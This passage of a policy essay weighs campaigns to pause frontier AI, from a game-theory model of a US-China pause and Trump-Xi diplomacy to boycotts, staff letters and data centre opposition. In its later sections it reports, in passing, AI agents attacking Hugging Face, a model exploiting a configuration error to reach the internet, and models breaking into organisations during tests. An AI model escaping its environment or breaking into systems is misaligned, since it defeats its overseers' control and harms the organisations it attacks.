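Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. A movement that can organise only in the United States would raise C there but not in China. If the two countries are level and each knows how worried the other is, we can use the same payoffs to work out what would happen next.

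| American C | China barely worried (C = 1) | China fairly worried (C = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 4 | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | Only China races | Both pause |

The objection is correct in the bottom left corner, where Americans become terrified of superintelligence while Chinese leaders stay calm. The United States would then pause alone, and China would win 82 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster would fall only from 15 per cent to about 12, a small benefit for giving up the race.

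If China is barely worried and the movement makes Americans only fairly worried, the movement achieves nothing, but it doesn't help China either. American leaders would like a mutual pause but can see that China will race, so they race too.

The movement does much better in the right-hand column, where Chinese leaders are already fairly worried. A terrified United States would pause whatever China did, and China would then choose to pause as well, so pressure on one country would have restrained both. The objection therefore depends on how Chinese leaders weigh the danger. Outsiders can't observe that directly, and Xi has a strong reason to sound worried even if he isn't, since it might persuade the Americans to slow down.

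### What the model leaves out

The model uses 0.15 for both the risk that a racing state takes and the speed it gains. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly small boost, two level states would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, to copy a pause. But a state might gain a lot of speed from a small risk, or very little from a large one, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

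The pause in the model is also less strict than the one campaigners want. When both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. PauseAI accepts that building it safely may never be possible. If a mutual pause meant that nobody ever won, and each state valued that outcome at zero, C would have to reach 5.7 before either would agree to pause. Zero is a low value to put on the world as it is, but it would certainly be harder to persuade states to accept a permanent halt than a delay.

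The model also doesn't let a state cheat by promising to pause and then racing. But its payoffs do show how much trust a pause would need. With C at 4, a state should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 31 per cent likely to pause too. With C at 2, that threshold rises to 79 per cent. A movement that makes leaders take the danger more seriously can therefore partly make up for weak verification.

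The largest omission is domestic politics, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They treat each country as one rational actor, but an American president may care more about the next election than about a disaster years away. A protest movement could therefore make a president pause by making it unpopular to race, even without changing his mind about the danger, but Chinese leaders would feel no matching pressure.

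Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' perceived C is rising, citing opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows how quickly C can fall when the government changes. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the prohibition the model is meant to defend. Anyone can check the algebra, but the claim that a moratorium may be closer than people think calls for more caution.

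### How campaigners answer the objection

PauseAI's first answer, which da Rui and Fournes insist on, is that it wants a joint treaty. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but a movement can't control what politicians do with its demands. Under pressure, Congress can pass an American law such as the Sanders–Casar bill by itself, whereas a treaty needs China's agreement.

Another answer is that the country in front has time to wait. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The model only partly supports this answer, because a lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less so. With a lead of 0.2, the United States would pause regardless of what China did once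 its C passed 1.4, instead of 8.9. But China would need a C of 3.6 before it followed, instead of 1.6. The size of the lead is also hard to know. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, and that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly.

Campaigners can also argue that a visible American movement would show good faith. Chinese leaders have good reason to suspect that an American offer to pause is a trick to keep them behind. They might believe the offer more readily if they could see that American voters wanted a pause, because those voters would punish a president who cheated. But Chinese leaders could also conclude that the United States is about to slow down anyway, so China need only wait and give nothing in return.

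The most promising answer is that China has its own reasons for restraint. The Communist Party has worked for decades to ensure that no person or company in China can challenge it, so it seems unlikely to welcome a machine that could. Rendall and colleagues add that a race is also dangerous for both countries because either could lose it or stumble into a war. These reasons don't depend on protests in the United States. They would matter most if Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was close and hard to control, but it is unclear from their public statements whether they believe either.

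### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments have been talking about AI throughout this argument. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed it in September, before Xi visited the White House. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at that summit to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to China's account, Xi also offered to continue the dialogue and to work together against the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump, however, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

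On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful because a treaty would need an agreed test for dangerous abilities, and regulators on each side would learn how the other thinks. But a company could pass every test and then train a stronger model.

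On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Until then, Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not legally buy by renting computing power in foreign data centres. China objected to the new rules.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the leaders there that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

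Trump was less consistent than his speech suggests. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Perhaps he objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept a deal between two leaders. If so, campaigners would do better to ask him for a deal with Xi than for a UN agency.

The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement's significance is unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm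 every strike, or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to the machine. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or who would check it (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Both armies could probably accept the rule, since few generals want to let software make a major decision. The rule doesn't restrict the training of frontier models. Bessent said that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

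At the Shenzhen talks, the American president rejected global rules, while the Chinese president asked for cooperation on safety. This fits badly with one part of the race objection, which assumes that citizens might slow the United States but that China would refuse to slow down. If both presidents' positions reflect what they want, campaigners in the United States are at least pressing the government that is more opposed to global rules.

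But Xi risked little by calling for restraint. He knew that Trump would refuse, and a country that is behind gains if everyone slows down. Xi has yet to accept a limit that would hurt any Chinese company. The cooperation he has proposed is mostly about spreading AI. In Shanghai in July he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer countries build up their own abilities. Developers cannot recall an open model once they have published it, so this policy could make a pause harder to enforce. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies.

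The autumn's events also show how easily a movement that asks for a joint pause could end up with a unilateral one. After Shenzhen, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that lawmakers must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. In the words VOA quotes, she did not mention a treaty or China, though she may well want an agreement with China too.

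There is no sign that Chinese officials saw the November rallies as evidence of American good faith, or noticed them at all. The San Francisco rally was small, and two days later Washington tightened its chip rules. Beijing had much better reason to judge American intentions by that decision than by the rally.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The mood has worsened since Shenzhen. Washington has warned American companies about new Chinese regulations, China has accused it of double standards, and the two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, Sky News Arabia reports. Chips and rare earths will probably take up more of the leaders' time than superintelligence.

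Xi would still lose little by testing Trump with an offer to limit training in both countries, subject to inspections. Western governments found in 1987 how hard it was to refuse their own zero option once Gorbachev had accepted it. Trump has made no such offer, so he could refuse much more easily, unless many American voters wanted him to accept. A strong movement in the United States would therefore give Xi a reason to make an offer, but it would also tempt him to make one he did not intend to keep.

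## Acting directly on companies, their markets and their staff

Campaigners who do not want to wait for Trump and Xi could put pressure on the companies directly. The main argument for acting without states is that a frontier developer needs customers, investors and engineers, none of whom need a president's permission to refuse to cooperate. Earlier campaigns against genetically modified food and supersonic airliners closed markets to those technologies, and they suggest how much such refusals can achieve.

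### Food that supermarkets would not sell

European shoppers did not reject genetically modified food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and priced it below the ordinary kind, and it sold well. A month later the British government announced, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, that a fatal brain disease had probably passed from cattle to people. By the time shipments of modified American soya reached Europe that autumn, the public had lost much of its trust in official promises about food.

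Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups campaigned against genetically modified crops and pressured supermarkets. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, so a handful of managers could decide for millions of shoppers. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed within about two years. Their customers gave up almost nothing, because modified soya was convenient for farmers but a biscuit made without it tasted the same.

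European governments also acted. From 1998 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for almost six years. Harrison estimates that protest made this halt 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, a larger effect than he finds for any of the nuclear cases. He has also studied this case in more depth elsewhere.

The threat of losing foreign customers then helped stop Monsanto from selling a wheat modified to survive its weedkiller. American and Canadian farmers already grew modified maize and soya, but much of that was fed to animals, whereas wheat goes into bread. Both countries also export a great deal of wheat, and millers in Europe and Japan warned that they would not buy the new variety. Because grain from many farms mixes in silos and railway wagons, a farmer who planted it could have put his neighbours' exports at risk. Farmers' organisations therefore joined environmentalists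 in opposing the wheat, and Monsanto shelved it in May 2004, although no government had banned it.

This is probably the best precedent for acting without states, but it stopped only one product. Farmers worldwide planted under 2 million hectares of modified crops in 1996 and about 190 million two decades later. European farmers kept feeding their animals imported modified soya, because meat and milk produced that way needed no special label. Argentina approved a different modified wheat in 2020, and American regulators cleared it for planting in 2024.

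### An airliner with nowhere to fly

In the 1960s Britain and France were building the supersonic airliner Concorde, the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144, and the American government was paying Boeing to design a larger, faster one. Supporters of the American airliner warned that the country would otherwise lose its lead in aviation. But an aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom that people hear all along its path. In 1964 the American aviation authorities sent military jets over Oklahoma City up to eight times a day for six months to see whether people would get used to the booms. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them.

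Citizens in several countries organised against the sonic boom. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in Massachusetts in 1967, and Richard Wiggs ran the Anti-Concorde Project in Britain. In Sweden the aviation expert Bo Lundberg supplied technical arguments. Large environmental groups joined the American campaign, and prominent economists criticised the subsidy. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the subsidy, and Boeing, which could not afford to continue alone, abandoned the aircraft.

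America's rivals kept developing supersonic airliners but gained little from it. Several European countries banned supersonic flights over their territory, and the United States finalised its own ban in 1973. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy Concorde two months earlier, when a ban was already expected, though they were also worried about the aircraft's fuel consumption and short range. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

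The United States lost very little when it alone dropped out of the race to build supersonic airliners, which is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a unilateral pause in AI development. But a supersonic airliner makes money only if other countries let it fly over them, whereas a company or government could use superintelligence for research or war without anyone's permission.

Governments made some of the important decisions in both campaigns.

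| Outcome | Who decided | Did it need a government? |
|---|---|---|
| British supermarkets drop modified ingredients | Retailers | No, though labelling rules helped shoppers choose |
| Europe stops approving modified crops | EU governments | Yes |
| Monsanto shelves its wheat | Monsanto | No, though buyers also had import and labelling rules to consider |
| Boeing abandons its supersonic airliner | Congress | Yes, because taxpayers were funding it |
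| Concorde loses its overland routes | National governments | Yes |

Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so Congress cannot end the work by withholding a subsidy, as it did with Boeing. The food campaign is a better guide for AI campaigners if they can find enough customers willing to leave.

### Quitting ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company so far is QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot. It began in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026). Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that the campaign claimed 700,000 participants and objected, among other things, to the American immigration agency's use of such tools. After OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War at the end of February, the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, according to Tech Newsday's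 *QuitGPT*, and soon more than 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

The campaign itself reported these numbers. Its total of 2.5 million includes people who pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, as well as those who cancelled a subscription. One commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that visitors to the campaign's website could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled, and that the counter seemed to include anyone who ticked any of them.

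ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even 2.5 million quitters would be under 0.3 per cent of them. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, about 3 per cent of the $20 billion or more in annualised revenue that its finance chief reported for 2025. The true loss was probably much smaller, because many participants had no subscription to cancel. The same commenter pointed out that a free user who leaves saves OpenAI the cost of answering her questions, though her departure might also worry investors.

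Independent data confirm that some people left. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American users deleted the app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. According to *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (Shopifreaks, 2026), uninstalls were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April. The anger therefore outlasted the weekend but was fading by April. Without the underlying numbers, it is hard to tell from these percentages how many users OpenAI lost. OpenAI also missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but the boycott had not yet started.

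Many of the people who left ChatGPT probably moved to Anthropic's Claude. Tech Newsday reports that Claude's American downloads rose to about 20 times their January level, although Similarweb analysts warned that the dispute over military work might not be the only reason. Switching made sense for people who objected to OpenAI's contract, which Altman later called "opportunistic and sloppy", but it did nothing for people who want a pause, because the money went to another company that trains frontier models.

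A boycott demanding a pause would need a product that people could switch to, just as shoppers could buy biscuits without modified soya. No large developer has stopped training stronger models, so there is no obvious alternative. Campaigners could instead ask universities and large employers, which buy AI for thousands of people, to favour companies that promise a conditional pause. This would reward the promise, but their purchases would still fund frontier research.

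Investors are even harder to turn away, because other buyers will take the shares that a few people refuse, as they did with the makers of nuclear weapons. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Arabic news site El Badil. About thirty people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York that day, and one of them urged others not to invest. Protesters at the company's San Francisco offices directed their demands mainly at the government, according to Africanews' *US* (2026). Some of their signs called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

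### Hunger strikes and a demand that might be met

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi soon started his own outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop its work. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, say publicly that he would halt frontier development if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi stopped for health reasons after about a week, while Reichstadter went on for about a month. Neither got what he asked for. A hunger strike usually works by making its target fear being blamed for a death, and few people outside the AI world were following these two strikes.

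Trazzi's demand became the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race now campaigns for. PauseAI made a related demand in London in February 2026, asking company heads to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules. Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined one of Trazzi's marches, wrote that he came because it had an objective somebody could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general.

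No company had answered the group directly by July 2026, Financial Express reported, but the heads of the three laboratories have all said something close to what it wants. In January a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he replied, "I think so". This was a clear change from 2023, when his boss, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause, according to Fortune's *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I* (2023). Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, went further in June and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

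None of these statements is the promise Trazzi asked for. Hassabis gave a three-word answer in an interview, Anthropic wants a mechanism that does not exist, and Altman hedged his statement with "may". The protesters may have helped make it normal for executives to discuss the subject, but a more obvious reason for Altman's remark is that his company's agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

### A promise that waits for everyone else

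If every company head made the promise, each would have agreed to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". This condition protects each company from pausing alone, which is why an executive can accept it, but it also means that no company has to pause first. They could all continue training without breaking their word.

Campaigners could partly solve this by adding a date. For example, the companies might agree to stop on 1 March if all of them had signed by then. But they would still need every signature. If there were eight major developers and each were 90 per cent likely to sign, the chance of getting all eight would be 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 17 per cent. These calculations treat the decisions as independent, but each new signature would put more pressure on the rest to sign. A company that had fallen behind might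 still refuse, because a pause would keep it behind its rivals.

Companies could also use the word "credibly" to avoid pausing, since a developer could always say that it did not believe a rival in Shenzhen or San Francisco had really stopped. Somebody must decide which laboratories count as major. A new company could raise money during the pause, hire some of the idle researchers and start training.

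American antitrust law creates a further problem, because it generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this when he called for tools to coordinate a slowdown. The companies would probably want an exemption, or at least an assurance that they would not be prosecuted. So the conditional pause would probably require the government's consent in practice, even though it needs no law in principle.

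An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would tie the halt to tests for dangerous capabilities rather than to rivals' actions. In one survey it cites, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A failed test gives every company the same reason to stop at the same moment, but a company that runs its own tests has an incentive to pass them.

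The conditional promise would still be worth having. A company gives up little by making it, so an executive who refuses looks as if he wants to race. The promise could also be harder to back out of than it looks, as Reagan's zero option was, although Trazzi needs every rival to accept and Reagan needed only one.

### Google and Project Maven

Employees can refuse to do the work, and their bosses cannot easily ignore a refusal. In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI through Project Maven. About 3,000 of them signed a letter of protest the next month. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles ruling out building AI for weapons. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud contract (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

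Staff protest clearly changed Google's policy, but it did not end Project Maven, which the military continued with other contractors. Google's new principles did not last either, and in 2025 the company removed its pledge not to work on weapons. It had also begun treating protesters differently, dismissing about fifty employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

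*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found that this result is typical of such campaigns. Across the 43 campaigns against particular uses of AI that it examined, successes were often partial, reversible or limited in scope. The study selected well-documented cases, so it cannot show how often campaigns succeed, but it does suggest that campaigners should expect to defend any concession they win from a company. Two Google employees described a similar problem in 2018, when they discovered a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine a few months after the Maven victory. They called their situation "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

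Researchers have also used this kind of pressure across borders. In April 2018, fifty scientists announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons. But a university depends on foreign colleagues for its reputation, and KAIST gave up little by making the promise.

Staff at rival companies have tried to act together since then. In February 2026 the Department of War was demanding permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then asked their own leaders to refuse as well, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Their letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*,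 addressed the problem of conditional promises. It said the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

OpenAI made its own deal with the department by the end of that month, and the boycott grew quickly. Employees had stated their position publicly in the staff letter, but only the executives had the power to decide.

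### Physicists who refused the money

Large numbers of scientists have also refused to work on a weapon. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept money from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. About 6,500 scientists and engineers signed within a year or so, including more than half of the professors in the country's top twenty physics departments.

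The programme still found people to do the work. Its officials said more university researchers applied than they could fund, and weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the research anyway. Congress gave Reagan less money than he asked for, but still several billion dollars a year.

The pledge probably had more influence as testimony than as a strike. When thousands of physicists said publicly that the plan would not work and would provoke the Soviet Union, it became easier for members of Congress to vote against parts of its budget. Few of the academic physicists who signed depended on missile defence for their salary, whereas an engineer at OpenAI who refused to work on frontier models would probably have to find another job.

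### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

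*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of whom withheld their names. The total soon reached 1,224. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces an early estimate of the percentage of employees who had signed at the three main companies. The percentages are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

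| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signatories are small minorities, but they include some very senior people, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company signed, and none of the employers that Zvi lists is Chinese.

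Unlike the Google employees who opposed their management over Maven, the letter's signatories had their managers' support. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman did not sign it, but he said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. No signatory promised to stop working if the government did nothing.

The letter also "does not ask any company to slow down at the moment", Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Individual signatories' views varied. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while one of his colleagues promised to fight against a permanent pause.

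Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the letter as far too gentle. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Other critics suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

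Sinofsky has a point about the executives. Amodei could order his own company to train more slowly, and he evidently thinks the risk of falling behind is worse. His criticism is less fair to the ordinary signatories, who can resign but don't have the power to stop development. An engineer who believes rival companies would carry on has a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

Asking the government to act may not be enough, however, when some politicians are asking the companies to do so. In September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to work together on pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Since the employees want the federal government to build the tools for a slowdown, government and companies could each wait a long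 time for the other to begin.

### Why staff have power, and why it may not last

Employees have bargaining power when their employer would lose more from a dispute than they would. Belfield attributes the successes of 2018 partly to the shortage of skilled AI researchers and partly to their shared culture, which made it easier for them to act together. Hassabis also once said that there were not enough researchers to go around, so individuals had "a lot of power" and could refuse to work with companies whose results they disliked.

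Researchers who resign can also tell the public what they have seen. Jacob Coxon's departure did not measurably slow OpenAI or Anthropic, but it brought PauseAI hundreds of volunteers in a week. Staff who stay can warn colleagues, insist on safety tests or argue against a risky project before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

But employers can replace staff who quit in protest. The jobs are well paid, and the people who fill them are likely to be less worried. If the most anxious tenth of Anthropic's staff resigned, the company would lose many valuable people, but those who remained would be less likely to object next time. A researcher who moves to a rival does not slow the race either, and may speed up the rival. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, finds signs that employees were already resisting military work less than they had in 2018.

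Share ownership gives staff a reason to keep quiet. An engineer with $4 million of shares would lose $2 million if a pause halved the share price. Anthropic's flotation makes this loss easier to see, because anyone can now look up the price every day. But being able to sell shares also makes it easier to leave, because staff who have already become rich can afford to resign on principle.

Automation is a more serious threat to staff power. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. People still chose what to build and checked the results, so a strike would have hurt the company. If AI takes over more of that work, a company could keep training models during a strike, and employees would lose their leverage just as the danger they described in the letter arrived. They are in the strongest position to refuse now, but most of them think it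 is too early to slow down.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers make a conditional pledge of their own. They might promise to stop work once half of their colleagues at every leading company had promised the same. Nobody would have to risk her job alone, and no chief executive would have to agree. But like the companies' version, the pledge might never take effect, and it would need people in China to sign. About a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" stayed anonymous even though their employers supported the letter, so far fewer people would probably put their names to a strike.

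Other workers could refuse too. On 20 October 2026 a coalition called for a national walkout in the United States to "freeze AI". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race and the nurses' union National Nurses United among the partners. Nurses who leave work could put pressure on hospitals that buy AI, though they cannot stop a training run. The protesters at OpenAI's headquarters also asked Congress for regulation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

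### Did protest cause the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused model training twice in 2026. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the first pause. In September, the company suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

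The timing of the protests is weak evidence that they caused OpenAI's pauses, because campaigners held protests in so many months of 2026 that almost any decision by the company would have followed one fairly closely. Hundreds of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 11 July, and ten days later the company announced the attack that led to its first pause. The second pause began about three days after the small march of 17 September.

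OpenAI's actions during the September pause fit a security problem much better. The company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the company made this public on 23 October. The protesters who gathered outside on 20 October to demand a freeze may not have known that training had restarted almost three weeks earlier. OpenAI restarted without waiting for other companies to stop or for governments to negotiate, and without meeting any of the protesters' conditions.

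Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to a post it published at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Security incidents are again the obvious explanation for the pause.

Protest could still have had an indirect effect. A company that knows the public distrusts it may react more strongly to an accident because it fears new laws or losing customers. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence that it happened here. The evidence for the nuclear campaigns includes McFarlane's testimony and the record of Gorbachev's remark to the Politburo, but nobody inside OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have said anything similar about the pauses.

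Some people inside the companies were genuinely concerned about safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This concern may have helped the engineers who wanted to stop and repair the system. It also suggests that staff can influence a company much more easily when they ask for a repair with a clear end than when they want it to give up the race.

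OpenAI paused twice without waiting for Google or China, which weakens the claim that no company can ever stop alone. But an 11-day pause puts a developer only slightly behind, and it returns with safer systems that it can use to train stronger models. However, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that had reviewed OpenAI's internal security, said they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they found.

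The American government had meanwhile interrupted Anthropic's business for longer than 11 days. Nolan reports that the company suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The order affected who could use the models and did not prohibit training new ones, but the government could enforce it without a boycott, a strike or the agreement of Anthropic's competitors.

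## Blocking data centres and the supply of chips

An AI company can replace an engineer who resigns, but it cannot train a frontier model without a data centre. Training uses many thousands of advanced chips running together for weeks or months, in buildings that need land, electricity and usually water for cooling. Developers now plan sites that draw a gigawatt or more. One gigawatt can power about a million American homes, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

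People who live near a planned site can influence some of these inputs. In most of the United States, a city or county decides what developers may build, while utilities and state regulators decide who may connect to the grid. Residents can lobby these bodies, sue them or vote their members out. They have no such influence over the chips, which come mainly from a few companies in East Asia.

### How Peculiar kept a data centre out

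In 2024 Diode Ventures wanted to build a data centre in Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City, Missouri. Pi and colleagues report that the company required non-disclosure agreements, which prevented elected representatives from sharing details with residents. Residents organised anyway, using material from a campaign against a data centre in Indiana. That autumn the city removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses.

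This affects future applications as well as the one that was turned down. Officials find it hard to refuse a developer whose plans meet the technical standards if the rules permit data centres. If the rules don't permit them, the developer has to persuade politicians, in front of local residents, to change the rules.

Pi and colleagues found that campaigns over AI got quick results when the harm was tangible and the institution had an easy alternative. Officials in Peculiar had one because they could leave the land as it was. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause got plenty of publicity, but the harm it warned of lay in the future and its demand threatened the whole industry's business.

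Residents can also go to court. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of land beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield because the county had not given the public proper notice. Developers later shelved the data centre campus they had planned there, according to Construction Dive.

But developers can sue too, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that some are already winning. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled. Construction of the campus, which will serve Oracle and OpenAI, began in May 2026, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026).

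### What opponents have stopped

The best-known estimate of the value of blocked and delayed data centre projects is $64 billion. It comes from Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on the political risks to data centres. Its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* divides the total into $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) says the estimate covers May 2024 to March 2025. Later estimates are mostly larger.

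| Period | What the estimate covers | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Cancelled only | 16 | $64 billion |

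The total for 2025 comes from TechRadar, and the figure for the following quarter comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The spring figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), whose headline omits the word "delayed". The last row comes from another tracker, Relae, as reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The first and last values are the same by coincidence.

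These figures can't be added together, because the first two periods overlap and a project that one report counts as delayed may appear in a later one as cancelled. A few huge projects can also dominate a total. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) attributed $98 billion to a single quarter, well over half of that year's total.

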